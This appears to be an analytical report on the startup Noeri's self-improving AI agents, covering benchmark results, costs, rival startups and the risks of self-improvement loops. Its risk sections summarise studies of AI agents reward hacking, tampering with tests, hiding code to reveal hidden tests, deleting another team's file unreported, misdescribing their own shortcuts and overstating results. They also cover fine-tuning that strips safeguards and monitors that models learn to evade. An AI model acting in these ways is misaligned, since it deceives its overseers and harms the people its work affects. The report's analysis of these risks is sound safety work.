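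Leaving out the flagship models could matter most on EnterpriseOps-Gym. Esakkiraja and colleagues quote outside scores for older Claude models on its IT tasks. Fable 5 reached 48.1%, while Opus 4.8, from the cheaper line, reached 35.5%. If Fable 5.2 had a similar advantage over Opus 5.5 on Noeri's tasks, it would come close to Noeri's 50.4%. Fable 5.2 would also cost much more, so Noeri could still argue that it is cheaper even if it could not show better quality.

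### Outside tests on legal work

Noeri's largest lead is on Harvey LAB, the benchmark that other organisations have tested most openly. Harvey, a company that builds AI for lawyers, launched the benchmark without a leaderboard because it expected the tasks to keep changing. Several leaderboards have appeared since.

In a typical task described in Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, the agent receives the files for a fictional $458 million acquisition, including eight important contracts and other documents that may be irrelevant. It has to find the clauses that take effect when a company changes hands, judge the risk to the deal and write a memo for the board. The agent passes only if it meets all 57 criteria in the rubric.

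This all-or-nothing rule turns small improvements into large ones. There are over 100,000 criteria for 1,749 public tasks, or about 57 each. If an agent met each criterion independently 97.1% of the time, it would pass

0.971⁵⁷ ≈ 19%

of the tasks. At 98.4%, it would pass 40%. Noeri's 22-point lead could therefore reflect an advantage of little more than one point in the share of criteria met. Real mistakes tend to cluster in the same tasks, so the true figures will differ. The rule still makes sense for legal work, where one missed clause can change the price of a deal. But about 60% of the documents from Noeri's system would still contain at least one failure, and a lawyer who doesn't know which ones would have to check them all.

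*HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), by the evaluation company Vals AI, tested 44 models on Harvey's 120 private tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 27.1%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 16.3%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 14.2%, GPT-6.2 Sol 12.1%, Opus 5.5 9.2% and Fable 5.2 5.0%. Noeri's 40.5% is well above the top scores on both this leaderboard and Mercor's, where the highest is 27.4%. However, Noeri used version 1.0 of the benchmark. Its standard errors also suggest that it ran about 190 tasks, more than the private set contains, so it probably used public ones.

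The models also ranked differently on Vals AI's board than in Noeri's test. Opus 5.5 beat Sol by 10.8 points in Noeri's test, more than three times the combined error. On Vals AI's board, Sol was slightly ahead of Opus, and DeepSeek's model was slightly ahead of both, but the gaps among the three are small enough to be chance. In law, as in finance, Noeri may have started from a base model already about as good as the closed models it had to beat.

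Vals AI fixed several faults in Harvey's harness. Previously, a run failed if it exceeded the amount of text the model could handle, and ended early if the model stopped without formally finishing. The judges could also miss documents that the model had saved under certain folder names. If Noeri's version had the same faults, its loop could have learned to work around them during practice, while Opus 5.5 and Sol encountered them for the first time in the test. Those workarounds would raise Noeri's score but be of little use to a law firm with different software.

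A document can also meet every criterion and still be inaccurate. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives no credit for work with a material hallucination, an invented or false statement that would mislead the reader on an important point. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria but averaged 1.68 such errors per task and scored 8.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra met 93.8%, averaged 0.06 errors and scored 15.0%. A loop that learns only from a rubric isn't penalized for false statements the rubric doesn't mention, so Noeri's system might do noticeably better or worse under this rule.

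Astra for Law 6.2, an OpenAI system with a built-in index for legal research, ranked first on that board with 20.8%. Large labs can specialise their models too, and a law firm would want to compare Noeri's system with a product like this as well as with Opus 5.5.

### How many tasks would repay the cost?

The costs in Noeri's charts can't include the cost of optimisation. Noeri's cheapest MLCR system costs about half a cent per task, and the standard errors imply that the test had at most about 120 tasks. Running them all three times would cost less than $2. An optimisation loop, which builds and tests one version after another, must cost more than a single test of the finished system.

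Noeri has not published its prices, so suppose that specialising a system costs $50,000. The number of tasks needed to earn this back is

tasks = $50,000 / (closed model's cost per task − Noeri's cost per task)

On Harvey LAB, the saving is $5.48 per task ($6.40 − $0.92), so about 9,100 tasks would repay the cost. The table gives the same calculation for all eight benchmarks. It compares the top system on each side except on AutomationBench and HealthBench Professional, where Noeri's top system costs more than its rival. For those two, it uses Noeri's cheapest system, which still scores at least as well as the closed model.

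| Benchmark | Saving per task | Tasks to repay $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey LAB | $5.48 | 9,100 |
| PRBench | $0.393 | 127,000 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | $0.368 | 136,000 |
| AutomationBench | $0.301 | 166,000 |
| MLCR | $0.127 | 393,000 |
| DrugDiscoveryBench | $0.123 | 407,000 |
| LabBench2 | $0.051 | 980,000 |
| HealthBench Professional | $0.006 | 8.4 million |

A large insurer could easily have 393,000 medical files to review, but few hospitals would ask more than eight million HealthBench-style questions before the system was out of date. Each of a law firm's 9,100 tasks is an assignment that a partner would give a junior lawyer. One lawyer completing two a day, or 450 a year, would need about 20 years to finish them.

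Better quality can save far more money than cheaper tokens. Suppose a lawyer charging $300 an hour needs an hour to correct each document that fails. Noeri's system produces 22 fewer failures per hundred tasks, which saves $66 per task on top of the $5.48, so the savings cover the $50,000 after about 700 tasks. The same reasoning favors Noeri's AutomationBench system, which costs 14 cents more per task than Opus 5.5 but completes about 12 more tasks in every hundred. Each extra success therefore costs about $1.19, a low price if an employee would otherwise spend ten minutes on the task.

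These estimates depend on which model a firm would otherwise use. On Vals AI's board, Muse Ember scored 25.0% for 12 cents a task, while Noeri's cheapest Harvey LAB system scored 30.0% for 35 cents in Noeri's own test. The two tests differ, but a firm that would otherwise use Muse Ember might save nothing on model costs. Prices also change. Franzen reports that Anthropic said typical work costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with its predecessor. Another reduction of that size would cut the Harvey LAB saving to $2.92 and raise the break-even point to about 17,000 tasks.

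Running the model in-house could cost more than Noeri's chart suggests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, according to The Next Web, although it uses only eight to 16 billion of them for each token. All of them have to fit in memory, which takes a server with about eight large GPUs. At $16 an hour, renting such a server all year would cost about $140,000. A company with a million EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks a year would pay 14 cents for each, seven times the figure in Noeri's chart but still well below Opus 5.5's 39 cents. With 100,000 tasks it would pay $1.40 each, and Opus would be much cheaper. A company could keep its costs low by sharing machines through a hosting service, but it would then own only the parameters.

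### From benchmarks to customers

Noeri says its gains hold on tasks its systems had never seen, which is the right kind of test. But new tasks from the same benchmark have the same style, tools and grading as the practice ones. A company's tasks can change more than that, as an insurer's claims do when it enters a new market or a storm causes damage nobody has seen before.

Noeri promises to need little labelled data, but benchmarks supply a lot of it. Harvey LAB's public tasks come with over 100,000 expert criteria, and PRBench has 19,356. If Noeri's loop was trained on these, it received far more detailed feedback than a claims department could give. The published scores don't show how much a system would improve from a few hundred corrections and a record of which customers complained.

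The results also don't show what happens over months of use. They measure finished systems at one moment, and rented models are changing quickly. When Shepard and Salimans (2026) introduced *AutomationBench* in April, the best models scored below 10%. Opus 5.5, released five months later, scored 56.0% in Noeri's test. Changes to the benchmark may account for some of that rise, but Noeri's 11.8-point lead is still small by comparison. A customer could keep up by rerunning the loop on a newer open-weight model, but would have to pay for at least part of the optimisation again.

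No outside group appears to have tested Noeri's systems yet, and no customer has published results. The closest thing to a customer account is the founders' story about the Stanford microbiology team, but that project predates the company and did not test the open-weight systems in the November charts.

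## What can go wrong when an AI improves itself on the job?

Noeri's benchmarks came with experts' criteria for a good answer. A customer's self-improvement loop would run for months on live work, where often nobody knows the right answer yet, and would keep any change that raised its score. Its results would then depend on how well that score measures the quality of the work, and on what else changes as the score rises.

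### Closing claims the wrong way

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score's designers wanted. Suppose an insurer scores its claims agent on the share of claims it closes within a week. The current version closes 80 in every 100, two of them wrongly. The loop then tries a new instruction: if a customer hasn't answered a question within three days, close the claim as withdrawn. The agent now closes 92 in every 100, but 16 of those customers still wanted their money and were waiting for a garage to send an estimate. If the loop goes only by the score, it will keep the instruction because the score has risen by 12 points, even though correct closures have fallen from 78 to 76.

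This does not require deception by any part of the system. Staff corrections may also take a while to reveal the problem, because claims handlers spend their time on open claims. The insurer could fix the score by counting only correct closures, which it can estimate by having a handler recheck a random sample of 50 closed claims. About one of the 50 would be wrong under the old instructions, compared with about nine under the new ones.

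Some agents go further and tamper with the measurement. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues described a case in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The agent sometimes claimed to have used tools when it hadn't. When the researchers had it work on fixing this problem, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers their checking program looked for.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

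| Model | Runs with cheating, average of 25 scenarios |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With so few scenarios, the figures are uncertain, and Opus 5.5's true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best closed models and the open-weight ones is too large to be chance, and it counts against owning a model. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, lists open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst. Noeri built its best AutomationBench system on one of Moonshot's Kimi models.

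Even a low rate of cheating can be a problem in an improvement loop, because the loop makes many attempts and keeps the ones that score well. A search like TTT-Discover's makes 25,600 attempts. If 0.8% of them were cheats, that would be about 200, and a single cheat that earned a high score could shape every attempt after it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how quickly a cheat can spread once it is on record. Its 17 experiments used 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Agents on a team could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Labelling a cheat "rejected" helped somewhat, but most agents still copied it. On new problems, with nothing in the new record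 to copy, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat still cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

These agents were working on tasks rather than improving themselves, but many improvement loops keep the same kind of record. For instance, Meta-Harness's folder of earlier harnesses includes the failures. Vaid's results suggest that once a reviewer rejects a change as a cheat, the insurer should delete it from the folder, although the loop would lose a little information about what failed.

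### Why catching cheats is hard

When an AI cheats, people usually close the loophole it used. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that this will eventually fail, because people would be finding loopholes by hand while the optimisation that uncovers new ones grows exponentially. The low rates of detected cheating in OpenAI's newest models are some evidence against this prediction, but they could also mean that the cheats have become harder to detect.

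Training can cause that. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes how a monitor that lowers the reward for every cheat it spots leaves undetected cheats with a higher reward than detected ones. The model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't see. The paper's alternative, GRAFT, lets the model learn from detected cheats but confines that learning to a separate set of parameters, which the researchers remove after training. In their experiments, this also removed cheats the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the task. So far they have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

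Another approach is to plant loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds them to a standard set of command-line tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one, without relying on people or language models to recognise a cheat. An insurer could do something similar in a test copy of its claims system by including a button that marks a claim as settled without paying anyone. An agent that pressed it would fail, whatever its score. The test would only detect the kinds of shortcut someone thought to plant.

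User reports suggest that the problem also occurs outside laboratories. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects public complaints about AI agents. Of its 3,607 incidents, 217 involved reward hacking and 45 involved tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that behaved well, so the numbers can't show how common these behaviors are.

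### Luck that looks like progress

A perfectly honest score can also mislead when a loop tests many versions and keeps the best. Say the insurer's system produces 20 versions of the agent, each of which would decide 60% of claims correctly in the long run. The insurer tests each one with a standard error of 3.6 points, as in several of Noeri's published results. Some versions will score 57% and others 64%, and the loop will choose the highest. On average, the winner's score is too high by

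σ × mₙ

where σ is the standard error and mₙ is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. For 20 draws mₙ is about 1.87, so the inflation is 1.87 × 3.6, or about 6.7 points. The winner appears to get 66.7% of claims right, but it is no better than the other 19. With five versions the inflation would be 4.2 points, and with a hundred it would be about 9.

This calculation treats the errors as independent. A loop normally tests all its versions on the same tasks, and an easy batch raises every score without affecting which version wins. With a correlation of ρ between the errors, the inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it to about 3.4 points, which is still as large as many real improvements. An insurer that ran such a round every month could receive twelve reports of progress in a year without its agent getting any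 better.

The solution is to test the winner again on fresh tasks, because the luck that helped it win the first time won't carry over. The new score will still have a standard error of 3.6 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

Testing on fresh tasks stops helping if the insurer keeps reusing them, because it then selects for luck on those tasks too. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes a loop that avoids this. GPT-6.1 Sol was asked to repair a small open-weight model that someone had altered so it no longer refused harmful requests. Over 12 hours, the agent could test its repairs on 338 questions as often as it liked. Another 337 questions were reserved for testing the final candidate after the agent had committed to it.

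The agent must also have no access to the fresh tasks. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. An insurer should therefore keep its final test claims on a system the agent can't reach.

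### Losing safety training

A model's developer trains it to refuse dangerous or dishonest requests. An insurer needs some of those refusals, since its AI agent shouldn't help a customer forge a garage's invoice. Fine-tuning on insurance claims does nothing to preserve them, so the model can lose them like any other ability the new training leaves out.

Training a model on harmless data can weaken its safeguards. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 chat model on a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of dangerous requests to which it gave harmful answers rose from less than 1% to about 16%. They also broke down GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by training it on ten deliberately harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents.

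Bad behaviour can also spread from a narrow task to unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security holes and didn't warn the user about them. On a chosen set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave malicious or alarming answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers. In a control experiment, the training examples contained equally insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a computer security class. That model did not become misaligned, so the deceit in the first set of examples apparently made the difference.

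Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect with bad medical advice, in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In one experiment they trained only a single LoRA add-on of rank 1, the smallest possible, so a company can't assume that a small update will change a model's behavior only slightly.

All these models are old, and the two later studies used deliberately bad training data, whereas an insurer's claims files would mostly be honest work. But Hu and colleagues note that reward hacking, too, may generalise to deception and other serious misbehaviour. A model trained on a thousand claims closed at the customer's expense is somewhat like the one trained on insecure code, so it might become less truthful in its letters to customers. This is a guess, but an insurer could test it cheaply.

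The damage is often repairable. In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples could bring a misaligned model back to normal. Finding repairs is also becoming automatic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train away ten faults, such as deception and flattery, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, and did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten faults already had public tests, while the insurer first has to notice that something is wrong. It should therefore test refusals and honesty, as well as accuracy on claims, after every update.

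### Agents that change their memory and tools

An AI can become less safe even without fine-tuning. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shuai Shao and colleagues studied agents that change their own parameters, memory, tools or workflow, and found safety problems with all four. One coding agent, built on a large Qwen model, refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first. After it had built up a memory of earlier tasks, it refused only 54.4%, though its parameters hadn't changed. It had apparently learned from that memory that requests should be carried out.

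In another of their examples, which is close to insurance work, a customer service agent had recorded in its memory that refunds led to high ratings, so it began offering them to customers who hadn't asked. Every entry in its memory could have been true, so a claims manager who read "customers were very satisfied after a refund" would have had no reason to delete it.

Shao and colleagues found that agents wrote tools with security holes and then reused them on tasks where the holes mattered. For example, a claims agent might write a program that collects a customer's documents into one file. That is fine when the file goes to a colleague, but not when the agent reuses the program to answer a stranger's email. Telling the agents to treat their memories as references rather than rules made them safer, but didn't fully restore their original caution. The insurer should therefore also run its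 safety tests after changes to the harness.

### Old mistakes and private records

An agent that learns from a company's records will also learn the mistakes in them. Suppose the agent underpays 50 claims from rural garages, whose prices differ from those in town, and handlers correct only ten. If the system treats the other 40 as correct because nobody overruled them, 80% of its examples of such claims will be underpayments. The next version will underpay more consistently, and handlers who have seen the agent do well on everything else may check its work less. Over many rounds, the agent's decisions could drift from what the insurer's policy requires, even if no single change looks wrong.

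Noeri promises that every failure and correction becomes a lesson, but this is difficult when nobody corrects the failure. One remedy is to have handlers decide some claims, chosen at random, before they see the agent's decision, so that it can't influence theirs. A random sample will include claims from rural garages, as well as types of claim that nobody suspected were a problem.

Claims files also contain confidential information, such as medical reports, and language models can memorise what they train on. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word, including some with people's names and phone numbers. A model trained on claims files could repeat one customer's details to another, even if the insurer runs it on its own machines.

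Removing names before training helps, though a rare illness and a small town may be enough to identify someone. The insurer can also plant a few records with made-up policy numbers in the training data, then try to get the finished model to complete them. If the model completes them, real records are probably at risk too. Information about individual customers is safer in a database that restricts who can see it. A record is also easy to delete from a database when a customer has a legal right to deletion, whereas removing it from a model's parameters may require retraining from an earlier version.

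### What human reviewers can catch

Noeri relies on human review of each proposal and on tests with unseen tasks. In its November post, the lab also mentions "safeguards built to make every result trustworthy" and includes a section on keeping self-improvement trustworthy.

Testing on unseen tasks works well against inflation by selection, but much less well against reward hacking. The instruction to close claims after three days would raise the score on new claims just as it did on old ones, because the score itself is flawed. Human review is well suited to catching this problem, since someone has to read the instruction and realise what it will do to customers.

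However, if the loop makes 500 proposals a year and each takes 20 minutes to review, a claims manager will spend about 167 hours on them, or roughly four working weeks. Suppose ten of the 500 are harmful in ways the tests have missed, and a careful reviewer would catch nine of them but a hurried one only five. Later versions will build on any harmful changes that get through. The insurer could reduce the load by letting the loop propose only changes that promise a substantial gain.

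The explanation attached to each proposal is only as reliable as whatever writes it. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested took banned shortcuts in a set of cyber tests. When testers asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. The institute used a language model to look for cheating and treats its rates as lower bounds, since that model may miss some cases.

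Models can also overstate the results of honest work. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Neither succeeded, and their write-ups overstated what they had achieved. A reviewer should therefore get the test results directly from the testing system, not from the agent's account.

When an update changes the model's parameters, the insurer has nothing else to read, but it can compare how the old and new versions handle the same claims. If it runs both on 2,000 old claims and their decisions differ on 60, a handler can read all 60 in a few days. This would catch a model that has started to refuse late claims, but not one that behaves differently only in situations the old claims don't include.

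Researchers are also trying to read the model's internal activity. Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a monitor from an early version of a coding model, without any examples of that model cheating. When reinforcement learning later made the model cheat more, the same monitor detected this and located where in the model's work it happened. The insurer could prepare such a monitor before anything had gone wrong, which would suit an improvement loop. The experiment covered only one kind of misbehaviour in programming, so it is too early to rely on the monitor for insurance claims.

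Rare faults will get past all of these checks, so the insurer should also give each new version only a small share of live claims at first. To be 95% confident that a new version makes serious errors in fewer than one claim in a thousand, the insurer must check about 3,000 of the version's decisions and find no serious error. If the error rate were one in a thousand, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 3,000 claims (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the loop produces a new version every week, few insurers could check that many claims before the next one arrives, so most would have to update less often.

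## How does Noeri compare with the other self-improvement startups of 2026?

Several startups now promise self-improving AI, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. With repeated optimisation, a program that repairs an insurer's claims agent might raise the agent's correct decisions from 60% to 70% in a month without getting any better at making repairs. If the program also got better at making them, that would be recursive self-improvement. People also use "self-improving" for the much larger project of using AI to speed up the research that leads to the next general-purpose model.

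A rising score can't separate optimisation from recursion. In the second month, a better program might raise the agent only from 70% to 74%, because the easy faults are gone. To find out whether the program itself has improved, the insurer would have to run the old and new versions from the same starting agent with the same budget. Let G(I, A) be the gain that improver I gets from agent A. The improver has become better if

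G(new I, A) > G(old I, A)

on average over agents that neither version has worked on. If the old program takes the original agent from 60% to 70% and the new one takes it from 60% to 75%, the insurer has evidence of recursion, even though its own agent gained only four points in the second month.

The September survey that drew this distinction sets out similar criteria: gains on the task, retention of existing abilities and better procedures for making updates. Wen concludes that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. Nobody has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

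From what it has disclosed, Noeri sells repeated optimisation. Its loop changes a customer's instructions, tools and models, and a person approves each change. Noeri also has a larger aim: it asks on its research page whether a system can learn "the craft of building AI". If its loop became better at specialising agents as it served more customers, it would be recursive in a modest way. But that would require carrying something over from one customer to the next, and Noeri promises customers that their AI stays theirs. Sharing a general lesson, such as keeping full logs, would probably be harmless, but sharing what one customer's AI had learned about which garages inflate their estimates in hail season would not be. Noeri hasn't said what, if anything, its system carries over.

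### The other companies

The table lists startups whose AI is supposed to improve through its own work, or to improve how AI is built. The amounts are for the rounds shown, and some of these companies may have raised more since.

| Company | Round | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor | What is meant to improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | April 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | Sequoia and Lightspeed | A general learner that relies on its own experience instead of human data |
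| Recursive Superintelligence | May 2026 | $650 million | $4.65 billion | GV and Greycroft | AI research itself |
| Ricursive Intelligence | January 2026 | $300 million | $4 billion | Lightspeed | The chips that AI runs on |
| Periodic Labs | September 2025 | $300 million | Undisclosed | Andreessen Horowitz | An AI scientist that learns from laboratory experiments |
| Noeri | November 2026 | $110 million | Undisclosed | Menlo Ventures | Each customer's agents |
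| Adaption | February 2026 | $50 million | Undisclosed | Emergence Capital | Models that adapt cheaply to their users |

Recursive Superintelligence, led by former Salesforce chief scientist Richard Socher, wants AI to take over the work of AI researchers. The similarly named Ricursive Intelligence was founded by Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who worked on automated chip design at Google. It wants AI to design better chips, which would then be used to train better AI. Each round of improvement includes manufacturing the chips, which takes months, so the process can't run as fast as one that involves only software.

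Ineffable Intelligence's founder, David Silver, led the work on DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and Silver wants a system that learns about everything from experience. Periodic Labs is closest to Noeri's scientific side. It is building laboratories so that its AI can run real experiments on materials, whereas Noeri has announced no laboratory.

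Adaption most resembles Noeri on the business side and is the only company in the table that raised less money than Noeri. Sara Hooker, who used to run the research arm of the AI company Cohere, co-founded it on the view that models should adapt continuously and cheaply instead of growing larger.

Two better-funded startups compete with Noeri or could supply it, but self-improvement isn't their main product. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a $12 billion valuation. Customers use its Tinker service to fine-tune open-weight models, but they decide what to change and judge whether it worked. Noeri's loop would automate both steps. This difference may not last, because a customer could have a coding agent run Tinker. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025 at an $8 billion valuation to train open-weight models in the United States. If it succeeds, Noeri could use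 its models for customers who want an American alternative to DeepSeek.

### A model that redesigns itself

Noeri's rival doubleAI, an Israeli company co-founded by Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance firm Mobileye, has published results on recursive self-improvement that go beyond anything Noeri has shown. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters but leaves its architecture, the arrangement of its parts, as people designed it. In doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), a coding agent changes another network's architecture during training. The agent examines the network's internal activity, works out what the network is failing to learn, and writes a small program that becomes a new layer.

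The reasoning is that gradient-based training settles on whatever reduces the error fastest, which is often a shortcut that works only on the training data. A network that has learned to sort lists of 8 and 16 numbers may still fail on a list of 11, while a sorting program applies the same rule to lists of any length. The company tested this on CLRS-Text, a collection of classical algorithms written out as text. A normally trained network did well at the sizes it was trained on but got 33% right at the sizes in between, and twice as much training didn't close the gap. With the agent's layers, accuracy at the in-between sizes rose to 79%.

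That result suits the method, because an exact program can solve the tasks. Much of an insurer's work, such as judging whether a dent came from hail, has no such program. doubleAI accepts that code can't capture the many statistical patterns in large datasets and leaves those to ordinary training. The agent's timing also mattered, since layers it added during training behaved differently from the same layers put in at the start.

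In another experiment, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model Noeri used for many of its tests, was the agent that modified itself. It added a layer that reads its own internal activity, and its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, rose from 64% to 71%, or about four more problems out of roughly 60. This is closer to recursion than Noeri's published work because the model is improving itself. But the improvement is in competition maths, and to count as recursion in Wen's sense, the 71% version would have to be better than the 64% version at designing the next layer.

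Noeri's results are more useful to a buyer than doubleAI's because they cover law, finance and office work, and include costs. doubleAI's results come from early experiments on what a model can change about itself, and a company with claims to settle couldn't do much with them yet.

### What $110 million can buy

Noeri's round is a tenth the size of Ineffable's and about a sixth the size of Recursive Superintelligence's. Going by the three disclosed valuations in the table, investors bought between 7.5% and 22% of each company. If Noeri sold a similar share, its $110 million round would value it at between $500 million and $1.5 billion. This is a guess, because Noeri could have sold much more or less.

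Whether Noeri has raised enough money depends on what it has to train. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in 2024 that some of the models then in training cost close to $1 billion. Noeri's entire round would cover about a ninth of that. Training can cost less. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its 2024 model V3 cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. Competing with today's general models from scratch would still take far more money than Noeri has.

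Specialising an existing model is much cheaper. At $16 an hour for a server with eight GPUs, the price used earlier for running DeepSeek's model, $110 million would rent about 785 servers for a year. But Noeri will spend a lot of that money on staff. If it employs 60 people at an average cost of $500,000 a year, they would cost $60 million over two years, leaving $50 million. If specialising one system costs $50,000, Noeri could do it a thousand times with what's left, and customers would presumably pay for most of those.

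Noeri's round is small for this group of companies but reasonable for its plan, because it lets DeepSeek, Moonshot and others pay for the base models. Recursive Superintelligence and Ineffable need more money partly because they want to build the general system themselves.

The number of engineers may limit Noeri's growth more than computing does. Noeri works alongside each customer's staff, and if each customer needed two engineers for three months, 20 engineers could take on 40 customers a year. Its loop would have to automate much of that work for the company to grow like a software business rather than a consultancy.

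### What the investors want

Nvidia invested in every round in the table except Adaption's, and also invested in Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI. Its investment in Noeri is therefore weak evidence that it expects Noeri in particular to succeed. Nvidia has a reason to support the whole group, since nearly all of these companies will spend part of what they raise on its chips.

Noeri's argument for many models also suits Nvidia. The largest AI companies buy enormous numbers of chips, but some of them have alternatives to Nvidia. Google designs its own, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. Thousands of businesses training and running their own models would have less power to negotiate and no chips of their own. But Noeri promises to do the same work with smaller models, which need less computing per task, so Nvidia gains only if companies respond to the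 lower cost by using AI for much more.

Snowflake and Cisco sell to the same large companies that Noeri wants as customers. Snowflake stores business data, and an improvement loop needs that data and a growing record of what each agent did. Cisco sells the networking equipment companies need to run models on their own machines, and owns Splunk, whose software collects and searches logs. Both investors could introduce Noeri to customers, which may help a young company more than their money. Noeri's product could end up working best with its investors' products, which is a risk for buyers, although there is no sign of that so far.

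Menlo Ventures has the most awkward position. It led a $750 million investment in Anthropic in 2024, and later that year the two set up a $100 million fund for startups that use Anthropic's technology. Anthropic went public three days after Noeri's launch. Noeri tells companies they can own an AI that beats the one they rent, and it mainly compares its AI with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If many companies agreed, any Anthropic shares Menlo still holds would lose value.

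Menlo may be hedging. Its Anthropic investment does well if companies keep renting AI, and its Noeri investment could do well if they switch to owning it. Menlo could also gain from both at once, because Noeri's system works with closed models and might send some of a customer's harder tasks to Claude. Despite sharing an investor with Anthropic, Noeri published charts in which Opus 5.5 loses. A customer should still ask how the system chooses between closed and open-weight models, and check what each costs on the customer's own tasks.

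Madrona has helped spread the argument as well as fund it. Wheatley reports that Guestrin told the firm's summit in September, two months before the launch, that one or two companies that own the models cannot control the future of intelligence.

### Does self-improvement compound?

Noeri can succeed even if its loop never does more than repeated optimisation. The higher valuations in the table depend more on the idea that each gain in AI speeds up the next. The best evidence on this comes from inside Anthropic.

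METR, the evaluation organisation, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

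The estimate is based on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

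METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the old rate of progress is 1 and the new one is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1, and Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without it. AI would then make progress

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times

as fast as it would otherwise be. With the lower estimate of 1.4 and the same 80%, the result is about 1.3 (1.4 / 1.08). Either figure would be remarkable for a technology that contributed little to its own development two years ago.

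Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) says Anthropic commissioned the assessment and points out that it appeared just before the company's flotation. METR says it took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

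The finding also applies only to well-specified tasks. The Associated Press' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out that restriction when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

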